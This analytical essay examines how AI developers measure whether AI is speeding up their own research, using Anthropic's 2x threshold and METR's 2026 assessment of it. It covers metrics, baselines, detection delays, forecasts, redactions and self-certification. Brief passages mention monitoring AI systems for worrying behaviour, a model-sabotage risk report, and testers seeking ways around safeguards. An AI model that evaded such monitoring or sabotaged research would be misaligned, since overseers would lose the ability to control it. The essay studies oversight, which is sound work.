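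Even a perfect trial would measure the effect of taking AI away today, not the effect of never having had it. Researchers in the group without AI would still use software that AI had written last month, so the trial would understate AI's contribution. They would also be out of practice at working without AI and would be working in a codebase built for agents, so the trial would overstate it. A trial lasting a few weeks can't separate these two errors. Such a trial also covers individual tasks, while the threshold concerns the progress of the whole company.

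### Which metrics help to identify the cause

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies and outside researchers could track. Seven are relevant to whether AI caused a speedup.

| Metric | Evidence of a contribution from AI | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing people with AI, people alone and AI alone | People with AI outperform people alone | Choice of tasks, skill of the participants |
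| Compute efficiency | Large and sustained gains | Bigger training runs, better data |
| Staff surveys | Larger reported speedups | Novelty, changed expectations |
| Researchers' use of time | Less time on coding and analysis, more on directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers doing the same work | Funding, the job market |
| Distribution of compute | More compute for running AI inside the company | Agents doing low-value work |
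| Compute's share of research spending | A rising share | A decision to buy more chips |

The other seven help less. Benchmarks of AI research skill show what a model could contribute, and most of the rest concern AI misbehaviour or how well people oversee AI. Chan and colleagues warn that their compute-efficiency metric cannot separate the causes of a gain, so a rise may come from larger training runs rather than automation.

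Headcount can also mislead as a sign of automation, because it might fall or rise as AI's contribution grows. A company that automated most of its research might need fewer people. However, Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is complete, because people still have to do the parts that AI cannot, and this could lead the company to hire more. Headcount is more useful for subtracting the effect of staffing changes from measured progress.

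Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics in combination, and the three cases show why. At the company that only bought more compute, spending on chips would rise while researchers' time use and survey answers stayed the same. At the company that sped up through AI, researchers would spend more time directing agents, and more of the compute would go to running them, while headcount and training compute followed their old trends. The steady company would show the same signs of heavy AI use, so only a measure of capabilities could distinguish it from the company that sped up.

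When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, it reviewed training compute, staffing data, surveys and interviews, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

### A low standard of proof

Each method is weak, so it matters that Anthropic asks only whether it is "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation. "Plausible" is weaker than "likely", and "substantially" need not mean "mostly". The policy gives no percentages, but an evaluator who thought there was a one-in-three chance that AI had caused half of the speedup could reasonably consider the condition met. On that reading, METR's 80% is more than enough, and even Tadepalli's estimate of less than half might be enough.

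The low standard suits Anthropic's threshold because crossing it leads to more logging, stronger security work and outside review, which are useful even if the alarm proves false. OpenAI has promised to halt development at its threshold, so it has more reason to require that the model be causing the speedup.

But "plausible" applies only to the condition about causes. Anthropic must still observe or expect double the no-AI rate, and estimating that rate requires estimating how much AI contributed. Suppose that progress has doubled compared with the past and that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. If the imagined company without AI has today's staff and chips, the multiplier is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. AI would easily count as a substantial cause, but the multiplier would still be below 2x. For it to reach 2x at the same 80% share, progress would have to be about 2.4 times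 as fast as before.

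## How long the speedup must last and whether a forecast counts

The date on which a company crosses its threshold depends on the multiplier, how long the speedup must last, and whether a forecast counts. Two policies that both set the threshold at 5x can take effect more than six months apart if one waits for six months of fast progress and the other accepts a forecast. At 5x, six months of work produces as much progress as two and a half years at the baseline rate.

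### What a waiting period costs

If progress runs at *k* times the baseline rate for a time *T*, the amount of baseline progress that goes by is:

baseline progress = *k* × *T*

Six months at 5x produces two and a half years of normal progress. At OpenAI's example pace of one generation every four weeks, the company would build six or seven models in those six months, each improving on the last as much as o3 improved on o1. A 2x threshold with a one-year waiting period would allow less progress, two years' worth.

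The May 2026 critique of OpenAI's threshold reached its estimate of about three years of progress by reading "several months" as six and assuming that the pace would jump straight from 1x to 5x and stay there. This gives 2.5 years, which the critic rounded up. But the critic thought the pace was unlikely to stop at 5x and expected it to move on quickly to 10x or 20x. Cotra likewise argues that the acceleration could compound very rapidly as better models speed up researchers further.

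If the multiplier itself doubles every *d* years, the progress made in a time *T* after reaching 5x is:

baseline progress = 5 × (*d* ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1)

The table applies this to a six-month waiting period.

| Growth of the multiplier | Time from 2x to 5x | Pace at the end of the wait | Progress during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 5x and stays there | None | 5x | 2.5 years |
| Doubles every year | 16 months | 7x | 3.0 years |
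| Doubles every six months | 8 months | 10x | 3.6 years |
| Doubles every three months | 4 months | 20x | 5.4 years |

The critic's three-year figure would be right if the multiplier doubled once a year. In the bottom row, the six-month wait delays the crossing more than raising the threshold from 2x to 5x does. The duration requirement matters most when acceleration is fastest, which is also when a late alarm does the most harm.

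### Why a short burst is weak evidence

A short burst may be noise, or a real gain that nobody can repeat. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend, probably because the model was unusually large. If an index normally rises 14 points a year, it rises 3.5 points in three months. Adding a 5.8-point jump makes 9.3 points, an annual pace of 37 points, or 2.7x the normal rate. Over a full year, the same jump raises the total gain from 14 points to 19.8, or 1.4x the normal rate.

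Todd faced this problem when asking whether three months of fast progress were the start of an acceleration. On METR's task horizons, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend line but well within the confidence interval.

A single jump is much less likely to be mistaken for a fivefold speedup, because in three months it would have to add 14 points, a year's usual progress, on top of the usual 3.5. A 2x threshold therefore needs a waiting period more than a 5x threshold does, but only OpenAI's 5x threshold has one. Anthropic partly makes up for this by also requiring that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. A one-off gain from a larger model would not meet that condition.

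### How long a doubling takes to show

Even without a formal waiting period, an evaluator who relies on test scores has to wait for enough models. Suppose that an index has been rising 14 points a year and the pace doubles to 28. The company releases a model every three months, and each score differs from the trend by about 3 points of random noise. The uncertainty in the new slope is:

standard error = noise ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

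Three releases lie −0.25, 0 and 0.25 years from their average date. The squares of these distances add up to 0.125, so the slope's standard error is 3 ÷ √0.125, or about 8.5 points a year. At the usual 95% level, the measured slope must exceed the old one by 1.96 standard errors.

| Releases at the new pace | Months since the first | Standard error (points a year) | Increase needed at 95% | Chance of detecting a true doubling |
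|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8.5 | 16.6 | 38% |
| 4 | 9 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 74% |
| 5 | 12 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 96% |

The true increase is 14 points a year, so the two rates can't be told apart until the fourth release. By then nine months have passed, and the company has made a year and a half of progress at the baseline rate. If the speedup began just after a release, the wait is up to three months longer. Noise would still hide a real doubling about one time in four.

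This assumes the evaluator knows the old slope exactly. If the old slope also comes from four releases, the two errors combine to √(5.4² + 5.4²), or about 7.6. The measured increase then has to reach 14.9 points, and the evaluator needs a fifth release, a year after the first.

An evaluator who tolerates more false alarms can get an answer sooner, as with the slope-ratio test of Ho and colleagues. Larger speedups can also be detected sooner. A 5x speedup from 14 points a year to 70 is an increase of 56 points a year, and two releases three months apart are enough to detect an increase of 33. Noise alone therefore can't justify waiting six months to confirm a 5x speedup, although the risk that the gain is a one-off might.

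Showing that progress is faster than 14 points a year is also easier than showing that it has doubled. If the true pace were 35 points a year, or 2.5x, the evaluator would need six releases over fifteen months to rule out a pace below 28, which is double the baseline. Even with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could not rule out a speedup well below its estimate of roughly 2x. That result counts as a doubling if the evaluator acts on the best estimate, but not if the whole interval must be above 2x. Anthropic does not specify which standard applies, and OpenAI leaves it to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

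Companies can shorten the wait by testing internal models. With monthly scores and the same noise, seven scores over six months would be enough to detect the doubling. In practice the wait would probably shrink by less, because successive versions of one model tend to share the same errors. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that Mythos was a single step up and the pace had otherwise not changed. Adding the latest internal models ruled out that argument and raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

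### Acting on a forecast

Even a perfectly accurate score lags behind the research it measures, because researchers do the work behind a model months before anyone tests it. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its filings for an initial public offering. Zinner reports that the company warned in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and added a week later that this had already occurred.

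OpenAI's and Google's speed tests count only progress that has already happened, while Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects. Anthropic defines a doubling by a year's progress, so a strict evaluator might want twelve months of observations, during which two years' worth of progress would occur. A forecast avoids that wait, and Anthropic relied on one when it declared its threshold met in November 2026. In the example above, a company that correctly predicted the doubling as it began would gain at least nine months.

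OpenAI also gives forecasts a role, though a smaller one. Its framework requires additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level, and the company promises to start work on safeguards once a system appears likely to cross a threshold. But a forecast alone would not halt development, because that requires a model to reach the Critical level.

Forecasts are often wrong. Anthropic's first policy required a 6x buffer of further scaling between a tested model and a dangerous capability. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind and dropped the requirement. At the baseline rate Anthropic later estimated, 35x a year in effective compute, a 6x increase takes only about six months.

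Forecasts of the 2026 speedup were too low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15–1.3x for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it found roughly 2x. A company whose threshold was based only on forecasts like these would have seen no reason to act, which is a good reason to keep observed progress as a second trigger.

A forecast also gives the company a lot of freedom to decide either way, because Anthropic does not define "expect". If the company's best guess for the coming year is 26 points, with a standard deviation of 6, the chance of reaching 28 is about 37%. The company has not crossed the threshold if "expect" means "more likely than not", but it has if a one-in-four chance is enough. The time horizon matters just as much, since a company may expect a doubling within five years but not within six months.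 A company could forecast a chip shortage to avoid the extra safeguards, or announce a crossing on equally weak evidence to look ahead of its rivals.

Outsiders can do little to check such a judgement, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. When a company relies on past scores, other people can at least rerun the tests on its released models. Zinner points out that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing some evidence, including forecasts for future models.

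A company could remove much of this freedom by defining its terms in advance. For example, it could consider the threshold met once it forecasts at least a 25% chance that the index will rise 28 points or more in the next twelve months. It could give each forecast to outside reviewers the same day and publish it after releasing the models. The reviewers could then check whether the company's forecasts were consistently too low and, if so, ask it to act at a lower probability.

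With that protection, a forecast trigger suits Anthropic's threshold better than OpenAI's, because a false alarm does little harm under Anthropic's but would halt development under OpenAI's. OpenAI could still use forecasts to decide when its safeguards must be ready, which would leave less to do during a halt.

### Warnings below the main threshold

A company can also prepare in stages, using the kind of earlier threshold that Anthropic's policy suggests. Anthropic did this in 2024 when it turned its threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint", which led to more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement has a similar purpose, since the company wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level.

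METR describes Anthropic's 2x threshold itself as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

A lower multiplier does not always give an earlier warning, because small speedups are harder to detect. In the earlier example, a warning level of 1.5x would be 21 points a year, only 7 above normal. Confirming that increase at the 95% level would take six releases over fifteen months, longer than confirming a doubling. If the company accepted a one-in-four chance of a false alarm, three releases over six months would be enough, which is reasonable when the only consequence is extra testing. But if the multiplier doubles every six months, it rises from 1.5x to 2x in about two and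 a half months, so even this warning would come too late.

Companies can get earlier signals from how their researchers work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI tracks how much its staff use AI agents, how that use compares with the cost of human labour, and how researchers spend their time. It also tracks results, including the number of experiments and its own version of the Epoch index. Use of agents should rise before the index does, because agents have to do the research before it can improve a model. But heavy use may produce little of value, so these signals are better for triggering a closer look than for triggering the full safeguards.

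Another approach is to act when the company can no longer rule out a crossing. Anthropic did this with its earlier threshold for automating entry-level AI research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

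The same principle would work for a speed threshold. A company could adopt the milder safeguards whenever the 95% interval around its measured pace includes 2x. In the example, the margin after four releases is 10.5 points, so a measured pace of 17.5 points a year, or 1.25x, would trigger them. After three releases the margin is 16.6 points, and even the normal pace of 14 points a year would trigger them. The company could lift the safeguards only by measuring its progress more precisely, which would give it a reason to test more often and build better benchmarks.

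## How Anthropic's threshold was judged in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. In November, it declared that it had met its 2x threshold. Between those dates, METR reviewed the company's reasoning twice, and in the autumn it made its own measurement of the speedup. By then the two organisations had similar estimates of the pace, but METR objected to how Anthropic had supported its conclusions and described them to the public.

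### The February report and the staff survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and Anthropic expects to publish a new edition every three to six months. In the February edition, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" because its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to fully automate research in any key field.

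As part of the evidence, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Opus 4.6, and none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, according to the AI education firm SmarterX. Sixteen people are too few to settle the question. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a unanimous "no" would be compatible with about 17% of all staff disagreeing.

The same employees reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%, which correspond to uplifts of 1.3x to 8x, with an average of about 2.5x. With Redwood Research's preferred numbers, a 2.5x uplift would make capabilities improve about 1.4 times as fast, and an 8x uplift about 2.4 times as fast. Anthropic was therefore below a doubling of the pace of progress if the average answer was right, but above it if the highest answer was right.

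In May, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating. Besides the survey's weaknesses, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. A company can double its pace while people still do essential parts of every project. The policy in force in February already covered AI that could "dramatically accelerate" research, so showing that Opus 4.6 could not replace researchers addressed only part of what the policy covered.

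METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the original report. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

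METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and more use of leading indicators, which change before test scores do. Anthropic had already surveyed 130 people in March. It had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, so the model METR reviewed was no longer the company's best.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August risk report addressed speed directly and covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the current version of the policy took effect. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model and that it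 did not plan to release.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also received a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded 2.

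METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. At that pace, two baseline years of progress take one year and about five and a half days. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than 2". The public wording was accurate, but it would also have been accurate at 1.2x, when the same progress takes twenty months.

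Anthropic also had to explain what caused the speedup. Zinner reports that the company was fairly confident factors other than AI had caused the acceleration in 2025, but believed its models were a key factor in sustaining the faster pace until July. Both beliefs can be true. If improvements were getting harder to find, AI help could have sustained the pace without accelerating it further.

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That minimum is compatible with a best estimate close to 2x, but a reader who saw only the minimum could easily think the threshold was some way off.

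### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then examined the company's data itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR accepted no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

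On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower. It covers only well-specified tasks and compares the current pace with an average over about nineteen months.

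The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR's results were:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

Progress sped up under every choice METR tried, but at the low end the acceleration was very small. The confidence interval covers only random error in the main analysis. The wider range in the third row comes from the analysts' choices, and collecting more scores would not necessarily narrow it.

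METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. The index may have underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look steeper than it was and the 1.9x figure too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores distort the comparison. The public results cannot show which is right. Testing old and new models from several companies on unpublished tasks would help, since no developer could have tuned its models to them.

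METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and that other factors probably influenced the initial speedup in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection, however, is about compute for experiments, which can grow faster than training compute. If Tadepalli is right, AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

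METR also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters because the policy counts a doubling only if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

### Why METR remained uncertain

Much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Progress on these tasks may overstate progress in aggregate capabilities, which also include open-ended work such as choosing a research direction.

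METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. It could reanalyse the internal model scores that Anthropic supplied, but could not freely run its own tests. This limitation matters more because those scores raised the measured speedup from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

METR adds that much of the unpublished evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. So even a reader with full access might not have reached a clear answer.

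Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they were meant to hide.

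The redactions change how outsiders should read the 1.9x figure. Mowshowitz argues that the AECI analysis is only the case METR was allowed to make in public, and that METR implies there is a stronger one. If so, showing that the index is unreliable would not refute METR's conclusion. But readers cannot examine the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

### METR's baseline and the policy's

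METR compared Anthropic's current pace with an actual past average. The policy uses two other baselines, the pace expected without significant AI help and the fastest pace observed over an extended period without such help. METR's 1.9x could be too low or too high as an estimate of the speedup over either baseline.

The 1.9x estimate could be too low because AI was already helping somewhat during METR's baseline period. If that help made progress 6% faster on average, the speedup over a baseline without AI would be 1.9 × 1.06, or slightly above 2x. METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down, suggests that AI was not helping much at first. It probably helped more by the autumn, when models were much better.

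The multiplier could be too high because the policy requires the fastest extended pace as the baseline, and METR used an average. The difference is small on Epoch AI's public trend lines, where progress from March 2024 to October 2025 averages about 14.3 points a year, including the jump when reasoning models arrived, and the trend after that jump is 14 points a year. The late-2025 speedup could matter more. If Anthropic had sustained a pace 20% above METR's baseline for three generations before AI help became significant, the multiplier would fall to about 1.6x.

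If METR's 80% refers to a logarithmic scale, the multiplier against a world without AI is 1.9^0.8, or about 1.7x. The ends of METR's confidence interval give 1.4x and 2.3x. For the central estimate to reach 2x, AI would also need to have sped up progress by about 20% during the baseline period.

METR's measurements therefore leave open whether Anthropic had met the policy's test. Cotra read METR's assessment alongside the policy and thought it had. That is reasonable if METR's baseline is a good substitute for the policy's and "around twice" is close enough to the threshold. A stricter evaluator could accept every number METR published and still conclude that Anthropic was slightly below the threshold. Anthropic avoided the issue by basing its decision on a forecast.

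### The prospectus and the Mythos 5.2 system card

Anthropic announced this decision in documents for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public, which requires a prospectus describing the risks to the business. The first version was in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Zinner compared the later versions with it and with the new model's system card.

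| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

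Anthropic said it based the final decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. METR published its assessment between the two amendments, three days after Anthropic wrote "may imminently meet". The published assessment therefore cannot have first alerted the company, although METR had already completed its work there when Anthropic wrote that phrase.

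The system card and the second amendment can both be right because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Suppose capabilities are now improving at 1.9 times the baseline rate, and Anthropic expects them to improve at 2.3 times that rate over the next year. Anthropic would have met its threshold, even though the scores of its newest model do not show a doubling. Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to meeting the separate test for AI that could replace Anthropic's researchers.

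The two statements are still in some tension. In April, Anthropic explained that the threshold concerned what Mythos Preview would do for its successors, because the model's own scores could reflect help only from earlier models. If Mythos 5.2 helps researchers build the models that achieve the expected doubling, by the April reasoning it should meet the threshold itself. The conflict disappears if Anthropic expects the help to come from a later or stronger model, perhaps one it has not released. But in the prospectus, Anthropic does not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects or when.

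By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had promised in the system card to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration, and in the prospectus it said it was still assessing the data. On 20 November, METR's Kinniment and colleagues published new evidence on capabilities relevant to AI research, but they had tested public models, so their results could not confirm a forecast about models Anthropic had yet to release.

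### What the determination triggers

Anthropic's main plan for this threshold is to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. The company warns investors that it may lose track of processes as Claude speeds up the company's work, and that those processes may then become difficult for any person or group to understand and control.

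The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. These checks would include studying the models' internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses.

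None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop training models. Its policy was once stricter. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that earlier versions required protections for each capability level and included a commitment to pause. In November, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

These mild consequences make the declaration less informative. A company that halts development because of a forecast shows that it believes the forecast, but one that adds monitoring it already wanted loses little if the forecast is wrong.

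### Can a company judge its own threshold?

Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it in April and July, supplied most of the evidence and made the final decision. It also controlled how much of the evidence the public could see. Critics of OpenAI's 5x threshold object to the same kind of self-certification.

Anthropic had a large financial interest in how people saw its progress. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered about 801 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. Rapid progress might attract investors, but the prospect of stricter safeguards might put them off, so it is hard to say which way the share sale would have biased the decision, if at all.

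The August report is better evidence for the objection. Anthropic privately considered it plausible that the speedup exceeded 2x, but gave the public a more reassuring description. This could have happened without any intent to mislead, since a company summarizing a close result in one sentence will often choose the reading that requires less explanation. Without METR, outsiders would not have known how close the result was.

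On the other hand, Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic volunteered a lot of new information, some of it rather alarming. The company let METR see data that developers normally keep secret and allowed it to publish criticism. In November, it declared the threshold met even though the public evidence left room to argue otherwise. If Anthropic had been determined to avoid the threshold, it could have cited the 1.4x estimate and waited.

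Outside review corrected some problems with self-assessment. METR found the miscounted survey answer and the missing argument about speed in the February report, and it told the public how close the August estimate had been to 2x. Because METR had the right to disclose redactions, Anthropic could not present the published evidence as complete.

But the reviews came late. METR published its review of the August report 113 days after the 15 July coverage date. At 1.9x, Anthropic would have made about seven months of baseline progress in that time. A reviewer working inside the company while staff write the report could raise objections before publication. METR came closer to this with its autumn visit, publishing its assessment a week after leaving.

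METR also had no power to declare the threshold crossed or require safeguards, though it could disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic has some internal oversight from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect a majority of its directors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission receives the prospectus but does not provide the missing external oversight. According to the cover page, no regulator has passed judgement on the document's accuracy or adequacy, though investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives Anthropic a reason to be careful.

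The November forecast is the hardest part for outsiders to check. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them, and its published work does not cover the determination Anthropic made five days later. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena could give legislators the full METR report and the evidence behind it. Anthropic would no longer control who sees the data, but legislators would still need technical experts to interpret it.

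A second evaluator with the same access could do part of that work without a subpoena. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on which reasonable methods it used, so it would help to know which methods another team would choose before seeing the result. If both teams wrote down their methods in advance and still arrived at about 2x, readers would have more reason to trust a conclusion whose evidence they cannot see.

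## The same progress judged under different metrics and baselines

METR's range of 1.1x to 2.9x came from analysing one company's index in different ways. The spread is much wider if the evaluator can also choose the metric and the baseline.

### Changing only the baseline

A commonly quoted doubling time for task horizons in spring 2026 was 3.5 months, or 105 days. Against METR's original seven-month trend since 2019 (213 days) and the possible four-month trend in 2024 (122 days), the multipliers are:

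213 ÷ 105 ≈ 2.0

122 ÷ 105 ≈ 1.2

For progress to be twice as fast as the four-month trend, horizons would have to double every two months. To meet a 5x threshold, they would have to double about every six weeks against the slower baseline and about every three and a half weeks against the faster one.

Even the 2.0x figure is uncertain. METR's unrounded estimate of the original doubling time was 207 days, which gives 1.97x, so whether progress meets a strict 2x threshold could depend on whether the evaluator rounds to whole months. The 95% interval for that estimate, 166 to 240 days, gives a range of 1.6x to 2.3x. The current pace is also uncertain. METR's results from April 2026 gave a doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, which is only 1.6x the original pace and slightly slower than the four-month trend.

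The two doubling times also come from different sets of tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January, it did not re-estimate the horizons of models from before 2023. METR therefore warns against directly comparing the old and new growth rates over the whole period. The seven-month baseline depends on those early models.

The required success rate can matter as much as the choice of years. Todd noted that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success, but on trend or slightly below it at 80%. Todd put the model's horizon at 14 hours for 50% success and one hour for 80%, a ratio of 14, whereas earlier models had ratios of four to six. If the ratio grew from 5 to 14 in a year when the 50% horizon doubled every 105 days, the 50% horizon would have doubled about three and a half times and the 80% horizon only about twice. Progress at 80% would then be just 1.1x as fast as under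 the old 80% doubling time of 204 days. One uncertain model score cannot show that this happened, but a threshold should still specify the success rate.

Effective compute also gives different answers. The 9x baseline in Anthropic's worked example is an illustration, not a measurement, while the company's 2025 estimate for 2018–2024 was about 35x a year. For a year of 81x growth, the two baselines give:

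ln(81) ÷ ln(9) = 2.0

ln(81) ÷ ln(35) ≈ 1.24

A year that counts as a doubling in the current policy's example would therefore have missed Anthropic's 2025 threshold of 1,000x. Effective compute would have had to grow 12 times as much to reach it.

Most of the difference between 9x and 35x comes from post-training, not from the years measured. The 35x includes a factor of 3 for post-training, which the example leaves out. Without that factor, the estimate falls to about 11.8x, and the 81x year counts as 1.8x against it. If the evaluator instead adds the usual 3x from post-training to the current year, the total is 243x, which counts as 1.5x against the 35x baseline. Either comparison is fair, but it is not fair to compare 81x without post-training to 35x with it.

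Definitions of effective compute can also differ. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asks how much more compute the earlier algorithms would have needed if a team had about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Suppose this adaptation always reduces the compute needed by a third. The 9x year becomes 6x, the 81x year becomes 54x, and the multiplier rises from 2.0 to 2.2, since ln(54) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 2.2. The multiplier changes because a constant factor doesn't cancel in a ratio of logarithms, as it would in a ratio of the amounts themselves. If the evaluator allows for adaptation only in the current year, the multiplier falls from 2.0 to 1.8.

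In 2026, Anthropic's capability index was rising at close to twice its earlier pace, so a small change in the baseline determines whether the pace had doubled. The pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and gave the current trend as 29 points a year. METR's ratio of 1.9x implies an earlier pace of about 15.3 points a year, so a doubling would have required about 30.5, or 1.5 more than the current trend. In April, Anthropic had published a trend line of 13.6 points a year through its frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Against that line, 29 points a year is 2.1x, provided that the index's scale has not changed since April.

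Some baselines are not comparable with the metric. Dividing Anthropic's 29 points by the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured before reasoning models gives 4.8x, nearly enough for a 5x threshold, but the two indices use different tests, and Anthropic's trend covers one company while Epoch's covers the best models from any company.

### Why the metrics disagreed in 2026

Cotra and Denain measured a 7.1x speedup in the progress of OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. METR's figure for Anthropic's index was 1.9x, or 1.4x with models from all developers included. Epoch's index did not break from its trend when OpenAI's loss did.

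These results are compatible partly because they cover different stages of training. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, while an index measures the finished model. METR's suggestion about extra output tokens could explain more of the gap, but it comes from a research note that, according to Techkoll, METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports.

The metrics also use different units, and there is no known way to convert between them. Epoch AI estimated that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's task horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch considers the two findings consistent. If they reflect the same change, it was a 1.9x acceleration on the index and a 1.4x acceleration on task horizons. A company with a 1.5x threshold would have crossed it only if it used the index.

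Companies can also speed up at different times. After METR's autumn assessment, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, by about 2x. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and took the lead, then Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and caught up. The industry's best models came first from OpenAI and then from Anthropic, so the industry as a whole had not doubled its pace twice.

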